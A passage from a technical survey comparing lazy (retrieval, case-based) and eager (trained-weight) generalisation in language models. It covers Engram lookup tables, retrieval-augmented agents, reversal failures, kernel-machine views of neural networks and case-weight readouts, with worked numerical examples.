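A larger datastore can also make up for a smaller model. Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, found that enlarging the datastore often improved answers as much as using the next larger model. Medium-sized models tended to benefit most. The improvement came mainly from having more passages that contained the answer, because the models became hardly any better at using the passages they received. It is hard to turn such comparisons into a general rule for how much extra text makes up for a smaller model. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026)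 points out that retrieval methods differ in how they use text, and that a fair comparison has to include storage, searching and the extra text the model must read.

### A lookup table that holds no cases

A model can also look things up without consulting any stored examples. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe Engram, a component that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University introduced in January 2026. It contains a very large table whose rows are vectors. At two of the network's 30 layers, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens of the text and uses a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any phrase into row numbers, to select rows. The model then decides how much of the result to use by computing

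$$\alpha = \sigma\left(\frac{\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{k}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's current vector for the context, $\mathbf{k}$ is a vector computed from the selected rows, and $d$ is their length. Both vectors are first rescaled to a standard size. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which is near 0 when the rows don't fit the context.

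The table reduces the amount of computation the network has to do. An ordinary model may need about six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person, while Engram can fetch a vector for the phrase "Princess of Wales" in one step. The researchers compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, one of which had 5.7 billion of its parameters in the table. The model with the table scored 60.4 per cent on MMLU, against 57.4 for the other, and 55.9 against 50.9 on a set of hard reasoning problems. When they switched the table off, the model kept 29 to 44 per cent of its performance on factual questions, but 81 to 93 per cent on questions about a passage in the prompt.

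*Memory for Large Language Models* discusses Engram and kNN-LM together as kinds of lookup memory, but Engram generalises eagerly, because training sets the numbers in its rows just as it sets the network's other weights. A row combines the effects of every training passage that used it and does not record the content or source of any of them, so Engram is not a store of cases. It also selects rows by the exact words instead of searching for similar text.

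Engram's hash function selects rows for every phrase, including phrases that never appeared in training, so a lookup never returns an empty result that could serve as a warning. If Engram contributes to a wrong answer about a drug, an engineer has no faulty record to delete. Changing the rows for the drug's name might correct the answer but could also affect unrelated phrases that share those rows.

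## Retrieving past experience compared with training on it

A developer with records of past tasks can train a model on them or store them for the model to look up. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, compared the two approaches using agents, which are models that act in steps and read the result of each action before choosing the next. They tested the agents on kinds of task the agents had not been trained on.

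### Agents facing new kinds of task

The agents worked in two text-only simulated environments. ALFWorld simulates a household, where a typical task is to put a candle in a drawer using commands such as "go to drawer 1". ScienceWorld has science tasks at primary-school level, such as melting a substance or growing a plant.

The standard tests for both environments use new tasks of familiar kinds. To make a harder test, Ferraz and colleagues divided the kinds of task into "easy" and "hard" groups and trained the agents only on the easy group. In ALFWorld, the easy tasks were to move an object, to clean an object and put it somewhere, or to look at an object under a lamp. The hard tasks were to heat or cool an object before putting it somewhere, or to move two objects. In ScienceWorld, the easy tasks included boiling and freezing, and the hard ones included mixing paints and testing electrical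 conductivity.

Each case was a log of one attempt at a task, with every action and its result. The attempts came from scripts supplied with the environments, and some had failed. For each new task, the system chose the two cases whose task descriptions had the most similar embeddings. It put them in the agent's prompt, each labelled as a success or a failure.

The researchers compared four arrangements. With retrieval alone, the model's weights stay as they were. With fine-tuning alone, the model trains on successful attempts at easy tasks and retrieves nothing. A developer can also add retrieval to the fine-tuned model afterwards, or put retrieved cases in the prompt throughout fine-tuning, so that the model practises using them. Ministral 3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, solved these percentages of the test tasks:

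| Arrangement | ALFWorld, easy | ALFWorld, hard | ScienceWorld, easy | ScienceWorld, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval alone | 54.8 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 18.8 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 98.6 | 34.4 | 38.8 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuning, retrieval added later | 97.3 | 67.2 | 54.1 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with retrieval throughout | 97.3 | 88.5 | 58.8 | 42.2 |

With fine-tuning alone, the model solved almost all the easy household tasks but only about a third of the hard ones. When it had retrieval during both training and testing, it solved 54 of the 61 hard tasks. When it had retrieval only after training, it solved 41, although it could look up the same cases. This suggests that using a case well is a skill the model has to learn in advance.

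Two versions of another model, Qwen 2.5-7B, also did best on the hard tasks in both environments when trained with retrieval. Gemma 3-4B, a smaller Google model, was an exception. Training with retrieval raised its score on hard household tasks from 1.6 to 73.8 per cent, the largest gain of all, but left its score on hard science tasks at about 6 per cent.

The evidence that retrieval alone beats fine-tuning alone on hard tasks is weaker. On ALFWorld, the gap was clear for both versions of Qwen, at 49 and 39 percentage points. For Ministral, it was 13 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −5 to 31, so it could be due to chance. On ScienceWorld, none of the four models showed a reliable difference.

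The length of training may also have affected the comparison. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1-8B, agents often kept improving at hard tasks long after error on held-out examples began to rise, which is the usual signal to stop training. Training in the ALFWorld comparison stopped after ten passes through the data, so the results may understate what longer fine-tuning could achieve, with or without retrieval.

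Retrieval increased the total time for the ALFWorld test by only 6 per cent. Adding two cases made Ministral's average prompt about six times as long, but the agent needed fewer steps, 30 per task instead of 48.

### New to the weights but not to the case base

When Ferraz and colleagues tested an agent on hard household tasks, its model had not been trained on tasks of those kinds, but its case base contained 1,805 attempts at them. This is like training a medical model only on adults, then giving it hundreds of children's records to consult before it answers a question about a five-year-old.

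Another experiment shows how much the results depended on those records. Without fine-tuning or retrieval, Ministral solved none of the hard household tasks. When given four retrieved cases per task, still without fine-tuning, it solved 7.1 per cent if the case base held only easy tasks and 65.0 per cent if it could retrieve from the full case base.

The reverse mismatch reduced performance less. With only hard cases to retrieve, Ministral still solved 40.2 per cent of the easy tasks, compared with 63.5 per cent with the full case base. Ferraz and colleagues suggest this is because hard household tasks often contain the steps of easy ones. For example, an agent that has seen how to heat an object and put it away has also seen how to put an object away.

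The researchers then varied the case base for three of the arrangements, using Ministral on hard household tasks. These percentages are averages over three runs, so they differ slightly from the earlier ones:

| Cases available | Retrieval alone | Fine-tuning, retrieval added later | Fine-tuning with retrieval throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,805 hard-task cases | 44.3 | 68.3 | 91.8 |
| 15 hard-task cases | 36.1 | 50.8 | 83.6 |
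| Easy-task cases only | 8.7 | 29.5 | 41.5 |
| Failed first attempts only | 0.0 | 31.1 | 60.7 |
| None | 0.0 | 31.1 | 30.6 |

This table compares lazy and eager generalisation more fairly, because both have experience only of easy tasks. Ministral solved 8.7 per cent of the hard tasks when it retrieved easy cases, and 31.1 per cent when it was trained on easy tasks and retrieved nothing. Llama 3.1-8B showed the same pattern, solving 1.6 per cent with retrieval and 21.3 per cent with training.

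Both versions of Qwen did better with retrieval. The standard version scored 54.1 per cent against 21.3, and a version adapted to long prompts scored 29.5 against 23.0. The standard version's result may be misleading. Ferraz and colleagues suspect that its original training included ALFWorld or something very similar, because it solved 30 per cent of all household tasks without help, while the other version solved 5 per cent.

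On hard science tasks, Ministral did about equally well with retrieval (15.6 per cent solved) and training (14.6 per cent). Every other model did better with training, though none solved more than 13 per cent of the tasks. So retrieval has no general advantage when a task is new to both the weights and the case base.

Training also does well when it covers the right tasks. When Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned the standard Qwen on all six kinds of household task, it solved 94.1 per cent of the standard test, compared with 83.6 per cent with retrieval alone. The eager system was therefore weak on hard tasks largely because of gaps in its training.

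High scores for retrieval on the standard test also need to be interpreted with care. *MemComposer* (2026) reports that retrieving similar cases raised Ministral's success on ALFWorld from 25.6 to 76.7 per cent, with no change to its weights. The cases came from the model's own attempts at training games, so the method doesn't depend on a scripted expert. But the standard test uses the same six kinds of task as the training games, so the result gives little evidence of how well the method works on new kinds of task.

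### Sparse, failed and missing cases

The main practical advantage of the case base is that it needs few relevant cases. With five cases for each of the three hard kinds of household task, 15 in all, the Ministral agent trained with retrieval solved 83.6 per cent of hard tasks. With all 1,805 cases, it solved 91.8 per cent. On ScienceWorld, five cases per kind of task did at least as well as the full case base. A developer who notices that an agent cannot heat food could therefore improve it by obtaining a few good examples and adding them to the case base, without retraining the agent.

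Failed attempts sometimes helped too. In one test, the only cases available were failed first attempts at the 61 hard household tasks. The agent trained with retrieval solved 60.7 per cent of the tasks on the second try, about twice as many as with no cases. The agent trained without retrieval gained nothing from the same failures.

Ferraz and colleagues describe this as an agent learning from its own mistakes. But the attempts seem to have come from Ministral before fine-tuning, since both fine-tuned versions could solve about 31 per cent of the tasks without any cases. The gain may simply come from the fact that a log of a failed attempt can show where things are in the house, which is useful even to an agent that doesn't understand why the attempt failed.

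On ScienceWorld, adding failed attempts to the full set of hard-task cases lowered the success rate of the agent trained with retrieval from 47.9 to 29.7 per cent. Even on ALFWorld, adding them to the 15 good cases lowered it from 83.6 to 70.5 per cent. The system retrieves only two cases per task, so a failure that closely matches the task description can take the place of a success.

Training with retrieval can also leave an agent dependent on its case base. On hard science tasks with no cases available, the Ministral agent trained with retrieval solved 3.1 per cent, while the agent trained without it solved 14.6 per cent. Such an agent could lose much of its ability if its case base became unavailable or held nothing useful for a task. The search alone wouldn't reveal a lack of useful cases, because it always returns the two nearest cases, however little they resemble the task.

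Refreshing the cases more often does not reliably help. The researchers tried searching again after every action, using the agent's progress so far as the query. With the original Ministral, four cases per task and the full case base, this lowered success on hard household tasks from 65.0 to 55.7 per cent, possibly because each new search removes the cases that explained the agent's earlier actions.

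### Facts learned in only one direction

A model sometimes learns a fact but can't use it to answer a new question, as when a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can't say who taught Aristotle. Lampinen and colleagues treat this as a failure of latent learning, which means learning information that is not useful at the time but may be later. Psychologists introduced the term to describe rats that explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. When the rats later needed food or water, they hurried to the right place.

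Lampinen and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities. The training data contained 20,000 facts in one direction and the reversed forms of 19,800 of them, so the models had many examples of reversal to learn from. The models could state the other 200 facts in their original form but scored close to zero on the reversed form. Models that could retrieve the original fact answered most of the reversed questions correctly.

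The same thing happened with simple codes that replace each symbol with another. For certain codes, the researchers left some symbols out of the worked examples but kept them in the definitions. A model could recite a definition from memory, and it could encode the missing symbols when the definition was in its prompt. It almost always failed when it had to recall the definition and apply it to those symbols. Retrieving the definition solved this problem too.

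The researchers guaranteed successful retrieval by supplying at least one relevant document, usually mixed with irrelevant ones. When they supplied only irrelevant documents in the reversal experiment, the benefit disappeared. In a real system, the right document is much harder to find for some questions than for others. "Who taught Aristotle?" shares two words with the sentence that answers it, but a question about which philosophers could have met each other may share none.

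The models also had to learn how to use what they retrieved. In the reversal experiment, one-eighth of the training examples showed a fact and its reversed form together. Without these examples, the model with retrieval answered only about 12 per cent of the reversed questions correctly, even though its prompt always contained the relevant fact. In the experiment with codes, removing the examples that showed a definition being applied lowered the score to about 6 per cent. Similarly, Ministral used retrieved cases much better after training with them.

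Retrieval helped less in more complicated settings. One experiment used a network of facts about categories, such as which animals are birds and which have wings. A model without retrieval could often infer a missing fact by association, guessing that eagles have wings because other birds do. When the researchers made such guesses less useful, the models with and without retrieval both did worse, and retrieval had a clearer but still modest advantage.

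They also trained agents to find objects in mazes, then tested them on objects they had often passed but never had to find. Retrieving past routes through the same maze helped, but the agents still succeeded far less often than with objects they had been trained to find. In one version, the researchers had to restrict retrieval to routes that began at or near the agent's current position. Besides retrieving a relevant experience, the agent had to work out how to adapt it.

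### Writing out the implications before training

A developer can also handle reversals eagerly, by working out what the training data implies and adding those implications before training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned the model on descriptions of fictional celebrities. For one group, the name always came before the description, while for another the training data included both orders. They then gave the model descriptions from the first group and asked it to choose the right name for each.

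Guessing among the four names would score 25 per cent, but the fine-tuned model scored close to zero. It always chose names that had followed a description somewhere in its training, even though they belonged to other people. The original model, given all the training data in its prompt instead, answered almost every question correctly.

The researchers had a language model add rephrased and reversed versions of each sentence to the training data. They also gave it the whole dataset and asked it to infer what followed from combining one document with the others. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset worked about as well as putting the original data in the prompt, and better on some tests. The computation happens once, during training, and the finished model doesn't have to search for anything.

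Even without these additions, the fine-tuned model did better than chance when the reversed facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge, perhaps because other facts pointed to the same answer. Some questions were difficult for every method, particularly those about a category for which the training data gave only one fact.

Changing what the model has to predict can have a similar effect to adding reversed sentences. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words. If training sometimes hides "Plato" in "Plato taught Aristotle", the model has to produce "Plato" from the rest of the sentence, as the reversed question requires. On the fictional celebrities, this raised accuracy from about zero to 45.0 per cent for a version of Gemma 3 and 86.4 per cent for BERT-Large, an older model designed for filling in missing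 words. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name the test would ask for.

They also looked at how the models represented the facts internally. The representations of a fact and its reversed form were no closer together than expected for two separate memories. Using a simple linear test, they found no consistent operation that turned one into the other. The models seem to have stored a second fact instead of learning that the two sentences mean the same thing, although the test could have missed a more complicated connection.

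Other results also suggest that the failure depends on how training presents the facts. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces it to reading facts in one order, rather than to difficulty understanding inverse relations. Training on both orders largely removed the failure. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data for a one-billion-parameter model and raised its success on reversed questions from almost zero to 50 per cent. Parametric models can therefore learn to answer reversed questions, at least sometimes.

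It is hard to know which implications will matter when adding them to training data. The researchers who enlarged Gemini's training data included examples of reversals in their instructions, so they had anticipated the kind of question they would ask. Adding reversed sentences prepares a model for "Who taught Aristotle?" but perhaps not for "Could Plato and Aristotle have met?"

Asking a model to find the implications reduces the human effort but doesn't make the list finite. Even if each implication combined only two facts, 1,000 facts would give

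$$\frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500$$

pairs to consider, and some questions need three facts or more. Retrieval leaves this choice until the question arrives, but then the system has to find the right facts. Lampinen and colleagues expect the two methods to complement each other. A developer could train on the implications that people are likely to need and keep the original documents for everything else.

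### Reasoning from the weights after the question arrives

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They fine-tuned it on two invented bodies of knowledge, but added implications to the training data for only one. The additions helped on that one, but on the other they gave no measurable improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, so the model had not learned to draw such implications in general.

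The researchers then trained the model to reason at length before answering, without looking anything up. Another model wrote a few examples of useful reasoning, and further training rewarded correct answers. The skill carried over to the body of knowledge on which the model had not practised reasoning. On questions that required combining two facts, the model did about as well as when it had all the training documents in its prompt.

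Pure reversals remained difficult. On the fictional celebrities, ordinary fine-tuning failed even when the model had 16 attempts at each question. The reasoning model did better by suggesting names and checking them. Asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken, for instance, it recalled an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist, and rejected each because the description didn't fit. Each check went from name to description, the direction the model had learned, so it never had to reverse a fact.

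This method works only if the model produces the right name and recalls the description correctly. There were only 120 names, and the researchers had given the model extra training in producing them. Even so, its accuracy on a single attempt was low, and well below its accuracy with the documents in the prompt. That comparison favours the prompt, because the prompt contained the whole dataset and the model didn't have to search a larger collection.

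A model that reasons this way does some of its generalising after the question arrives, as a lazy learner does, but it stores no cases. It can therefore answer questions that nobody foresaw during training without relying on a successful search. But if it recalls a description incorrectly while checking a name, it has no stored record to correct it against.

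## Writing a network's answer as a sum over its training cases

A trained network does not keep a store of its training cases, but several mathematical results express its answer as a weighted sum over them. A system that averages its nearest neighbours also computes such a sum. If the similarity were more than formal, the distinction between lazy and eager systems would matter much less, and engineers could trace a network's answer to particular cases.

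### Weighted sums of stored answers

The simplest sum of this kind is kernel regression, which statisticians introduced in 1964. It averages the stored answers and gives more weight to cases that resemble the query:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_i \frac{K(x,x_i)}{\sum_j K(x,x_j)}\; y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the answer stored with case $i$, and the kernel $K$ measures similarity. This is the average that gave 3.98 for the square of 4, with more than 99 per cent of the weight on the stored square of 2. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so each can be read as a case's share of the answer.

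A kernel machine also compares the query with stored cases, but training chooses a coefficient $a_i$ for each case:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i a_i K(x,x_i)$$

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) gives the strict definition of a kernel machine. The coefficients and the constant $b$ must not depend on the query, and the kernel must be symmetric and positive semi-definite. In effect, $K(x,x')$ has to be the dot product of two lists of features, one for each input. A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. A radial basis function network with one unit centred on each training example, all of the same width, is a kernel machine.

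### Networks whose weights barely move

Training changes a network's weights $w$ in small steps that reduce its errors. With squared error, a step of size $\epsilon$ changes them by

$$\Delta w = \epsilon \sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)\, \nabla f(x_i)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$ lists how much the output for case $i$ would change per unit change in each weight. For a small step, the output for a query $x$ changes by about $\nabla f(x) \cdot \Delta w$, which gives

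$$\Delta f(x) \approx \epsilon \sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)\, K(x,x_i), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')$$

Two inputs are similar in this sense if changing the same weights affects both outputs in the same way. Suppose the query has a similarity of 2 to case A, where the output is 3 too low, and 0.5 to case B, where it is 4 too high. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the step raises the answer to the query by $0.1 \times (3 \times 2 - 4 \times 0.5) = 0.4$.

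The gradients depend on the weights, so $K$ normally changes during training. If the weights barely move, $K$ stays almost the same and the steps add up to

$$f(x) \approx f_0(x) + \sum_i a_i K(x,x_i)$$

where $f_0$ is the untrained network and $a_i$ is $\epsilon$ times the sum of case $i$'s errors over all the steps. No $a_i$ depends on the query, so apart from $f_0$ this is a kernel machine.

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) named this $K$ and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit where the layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide. Each unit then changes very little, but together the changes are large enough for the network to learn. According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), a sufficiently wide network makes nearly the same error on new data as the matching kernel method.

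In the infinite limit, the kernel depends on the network's depth, the function its units compute and the spread of its starting weights, but not on the training data. Such a network resembles a case-based reasoner whose designers fixed the similarity measure before seeing any cases.

Practical networks usually do better than this. Chizat and colleagues, who call training of this kind "lazy", show that a small network can fit the same observations with or without finding the features behind them. It found them when its weights moved freely, but not when the weights barely moved. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes networks limited to lazy training as significantly less powerful, and adds that even infinitely wide networks need not train that way.

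### The path kernel

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, removed the requirement that the weights barely move. Domingos, who had earlier designed RISE, let the similarity change and added it up along the path that the weights follow during training:

$$K_{\text{path}}(x,x') = \int \nabla f(x; w(t)) \cdot \nabla f(x'; w(t))\, dt$$

The theorem covers any architecture, provided that the output and the loss are differentiable and that training uses gradient descent with steps that shrink towards zero. The trained model is then

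$$f(x) = b + \sum_i a_i K_{\text{path}}(x,x_i)$$

where $b$ is the untrained model's output. With squared error, $a_i$ is the average of case $i$'s error during training, weighted by the case's similarity to the query at each moment. Domingos concluded that a network's weights are in effect a "superposition" of its training examples, and that deep learning may not discover new features as people commonly suppose.

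The main objection is that $a_i$ and $b$ depend on the query, while the strict definition requires them to be constant. Domingos acknowledges the dependence but argues that the $a_i$ play much the same role as ordinary coefficients. A small example suggests otherwise. Suppose the output for one training case is 1 too low in the first half of training and 1 too high in the second. A query whose similarity to the case is 3 in the first half and 1 in the second gets $a_i = (3-1)/4 = 0.5$, and a query with those similarities reversed gets $a_i = -0.5$. The case raises one answer and lowers the other even though both queries have the same total similarity to it, which cannot happen in an ordinary kernel machine.

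Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, also find this dependence hard to interpret. They point out that the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine, a weaker claim than Domingos's.

Real training also takes steps of finite size. Domingos considered the smooth path a good approximation, but Bell and colleagues found that it introduced significant errors. They derived a sum that is exact for finite steps. For common classifiers, it reduces to a single kernel machine if the untrained network gives every input the same output. However, the kernel treats a training case differently from an identical query, and computing it requires the weights from every step of training.

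In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) extended the theorem to Adam and other common optimisers. Their result describes the output averaged over random choices of training batches, not the output of a single trained network, and it leaves an error proportional to the step size. They interpret training as storing information in a memory of features, from which the network retrieves it when given a query.

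Unlike deleting a case from a case base, removing one case's term from the sum does not give the answer that the network would have reached without that case. Training without the case would have changed the path of the weights, and with it every other case's errors and similarities.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a network relies on cases near the query. For the formula $y = wx$, the kernel is proportional to $xx'$, which makes 2 more similar to 100 than to itself. Domingos suggests that the theorem helps explain why networks can fail far from their training data. Courtois and colleagues found that networks could solve some simple tasks perfectly but failed to extrapolate on a harder one, recovering a shape from its boundary. The theorem applies in both situations, so it can't by itself predict which networks will extrapolate.

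### Choosing by past results

Economists have used a similar sum to describe how people make decisions. In case-based decision theory, which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) proposed, a person remembers cases that each consist of a problem $q$, an act $a$ and a result $r$. Faced with a new problem $p$, the person values an act at

$$U(a) = \sum_{(q,a,r) \in M} s(p,q)\, u(r)$$

where $M$ is the person's memory, $s$ is the similarity of two problems and $u$ is the utility of a result. The sum covers only the cases in which the person chose that act. A utility of zero marks the person's aspiration level, a result that is neither pleasing nor disappointing. Suppose an act once led to a result worth 5 in a problem with a similarity of 0.8, and once to a result worth −10 in a problem with a similarity of 0.3. Its value is $4 - 3 = 1$, so the person prefers it to an act never tried, which scores zero.

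Giving every untried act the same score is unrealistic. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, give the example of a woman considering buying a house in a neighbourhood where she once owned another. She has never lived in this house, but her experience of the old one surely matters. The 1997 version of the theory therefore compares acts as well as problems.

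It also shows how to infer similarities from a person's preferences under different imagined histories. The central condition is that if the person prefers one act to another under each of two histories, they must also prefer it under the two added together. Gilboa and Schmeidler think this condition is sensible in some situations but say it can fail in others. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002) later also derived the utilities from preferences.

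### Case weights from a trained network

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, looked for this kind of sum in trained networks. Their method needs only the finished network, not the path of its training. They take the network's last hidden layer, which turns each input $x$ into a list of $H$ features, $\phi(x)$, and keep it fixed. They then fit a linear readout, a formula that predicts the return $r_i(a)$ of action $a$ in case $i$ by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding up the results. When they fit it by least squares, its score for a query is

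$$\hat{Q}(x,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i(x)\, r_i(a), \qquad \alpha_i(x) = \phi(x_i)^\top G^{-1} \phi(x)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training cases, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is the weight of case $i$ for the query $x$. The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a single number. The matrix $G = \sum_i \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$ is $H \times H$, and each entry is the product of two features, summed over all the cases. Multiplying by its inverse, $G^{-1}$, corrects for features that are large or overlap. The inverse exists only if no feature is a combination of the others, so the experiments used a slightly modified fit to avoid this problem. The weights are the same for every action.

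Suppose a clinic trains a network on three adults. The network describes each patient by two features and scores how well the patient would do under each treatment. It gives a five-year-old the same feature values as patient A, one of the adults, because it didn't learn to use age during training.

| Patient | Features | Return, standard dose | Return, referral | Weight for the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
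| A | (1, 0) | 9 | 3 | 2/3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 3 | 9 | −1/3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 6 | 6 | 1/3 |

The weights come from

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The standard dose scores $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 9 - \tfrac{1}{3}\times 3 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 6 = 7$, and referral scores $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 3 - \tfrac{1}{3}\times 9 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 6 = 1$, so the readout ranks the standard dose 6 points higher. Patient A contributes 4 of those points. Patient B does much better with a referral, and contributes the other 2 only because B's weight is negative.

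A negative weight makes no sense as a measure of relevance, because an irrelevant case should have a weight of zero. Yan and colleagues therefore interpret the weights as relevance only when none is negative. The 1997 version of the decision theory allows negative similarities, and it allows adding the same amount to every act's similarity to a remembered case. But removing B's negative weight this way would make B's good result after a referral count in favour of the dose, which is no easier to interpret.

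Yan and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial task, using 500 training cases whose returns came from a case-based rule with 20 hidden cases. The readout accounted for 99.98 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, but it was much less accurate at assigning credit to individual cases. Its contributions had a correlation of 0.60 with reference values, and only 39 per cent of the cases that appeared in either top 30 appeared in both. The reference values are also questionable, because they divide the credit among the 500 training cases instead of the 20 hidden cases that produced the data.

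The second task used records of electricity demand from PJM, an American grid operator, with invented returns for three bids. Yan and colleagues compared the network with a separate, explicit case-based model that combined the returns of the 50 most similar cases, using non-negative weights. The two models chose the same bid for 95.9 per cent of inputs, but their scores for the bid labelled "aggressive" had a correlation of only 0.112. Because models can choose the same bid while scoring another differently, matching choices are weak evidence that they use cases in the same way.

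That comparison did not involve the weights $\alpha_i(x)$. Yan and colleagues examined these weights for 250 bidding inputs. Every input had some negative weights, and on average 44 per cent were negative. Setting the negative weights to zero might change the scores a great deal. Yan and colleagues did not measure the change, but the upper limit they could prove for it was typically 39 times the whole range of the scores.

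Negative weights don't prove that a task is unsuited to case-based reasoning. They also occurred for every query examined in the artificial task, where a case-based rule had produced the data.

An explanation that shows only a few training cases can mislead, even when all the weights are positive. In one bidding decision, the readout scored the low bid 7.99 points above the medium one. Yan and colleagues list three cases that supported this choice and three that opposed it, all with positive weights. Together these six cases counted against the choice by 0.70 points, while the other 13,426 training cases favoured it by 8.70. In a nearest-neighbour system that uses six cases, no other cases would contribute to the answer.

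### A sum without retrieval

The readout chose the same action as the network for 99.2 per cent of inputs in the bidding task, 98.3 per cent in a task based on income records and 95.3 per cent in one based on credit records. This agreement is less surprising because the readout largely repeats the last stage of the networks' training. The networks' own output layers were also linear, and training had fitted them to the same returns by squared error.

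Any least-squares readout can be rewritten as a sum over cases. The flat line $y = 2$, fitted to the squares of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, uses the features $(1, x)$, and the formula gives

$$\alpha_i(x) = \frac{1}{5} + \frac{x\,x_i}{10}$$

For the query 4, the weights are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Multiplying them by the stored answers 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4 and adding the products gives 2. The line is still a clear example of eager generalisation, because an engineer could delete all five records before the query arrived without changing the answer.

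The clinic's readout can likewise be computed in either order. An eager system works out the coefficients for the standard dose, which are 7 and 1, and multiplies them by the child's features. A lazy system works out the three weights and uses them to add up the patients' returns. Both get 7, so the fact that the answer can be written as a sum over the patients doesn't show which calculation the network performs. It performs the first, because it no longer has the returns.

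Yan and colleagues could also write the sum for an untrained network, whose scores had a correlation of only 0.059 with the correct ones. A weighted vote of its 30 highest-weighted cases still picked the right action for 88.5 per cent of queries, compared with 94.5 per cent for the trained network. A list of cases that seem to support a decision is therefore poor evidence of what the network has learned. Removing the ten top-ranked supporting cases and refitting the readout had no clear effect.

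More than one set of weights can also produce the same score. The readout's own estimates for patients A, B and C on the standard dose are 7, 1 and 8. Weighting them by 2/3, −1/3 and 1/3 and adding the results gives the child's score of 7. The weights 1, 0 and 0, which copy the estimate for A, also give 7. This second set has no negative weights and looks just like retrieving the nearest case, but both sets describe the same readout.

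The coefficient $\alpha_i(x)$ measures how far the readout's score would move if someone changed the recorded return of case $i$ by one point. If a clerk records the square of 1 as 10 instead of 1, the line's answer for 4 rises by $0.6 \times 9 = 5.4$, from 2 to 7.4. This could help an engineer trace a bad record. In a network, however, the bad record may also have influenced the features during training, and correcting the return in the sum would not change those features.

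The features are also the similarity measure, and the network learned them before the query arrived. The five-year-old resembles patient A because those features do not depend on age. The features also determine whether the sum can be used to detect an unfamiliar query. One possible warning is the total of the squared weights. In the squares example, this total is 0.225 for the query 0.5 and 1.8 for the query 4. For the child it is 0.67, exactly the same as for patient A, so the clinic would get no warning.

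## Testing whether networks rely on nearby cases or general rules

Even an untrained network's answer can be written as a sum over training cases, so the sum does not show how a network generalises. Researchers learn more from experiments in which they withhold some training cases or a particular combination of features, or delete part of the trained network, and then measure what it still gets right.

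These researchers often call a network "case-based" to describe its behaviour, but the network generalises eagerly and does not retrieve stored cases. "Case-like" and "rule-like" are less misleading terms for the two patterns of behaviour.

### Removing the nearby cases

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to add two numbers from 0 to 99. When they trained the model on a random 70 per cent of the 10,000 possible sums, it got all the others right. They then withheld a square block of 441 sums, in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, and trained the model on everything else. The model now had more than 95 per cent of the sums to learn from. It answered correctly near the edges of the block but failed in the middle.

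If a random split leaves 50 + 50 out of the training set, 50 + 51 is probably still there. Withholding a block removes such neighbours too. When the block was only 10 wide, with every sum in it within six steps of a training case, GPT-2 got all the withheld sums right. Hu and colleagues therefore concluded that the model relied on surrounding cases and had not learned to add. They found similar holes in accuracy in four other tasks, including addition in base 9 and puzzles about chickens and rabbits on a farm. The holes remained when they balanced how often each digit appeared in training.

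Teaching GPT-2 to write out column addition, digit by digit, changed which sums it got wrong. The model could now do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The sums withheld from training included every pair of numbers in the forties, so the model never saw 4 + 4 in the tens column. It could learn that 4 + 4 = 8 from the units column, but nothing is ever carried into that column, so it had never seen the 4 + 4 + 1 needed for 47 + 48.

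Hu and colleagues count this as case-based too, which is debatable. By their own definition, a model follows rules if it needs a finite set of basic steps that a reasonable training set can easily cover, and column addition needs only 200 (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry). GPT-2 combined familiar steps into sums it had never seen, but it couldn't work out a missing step from the others.

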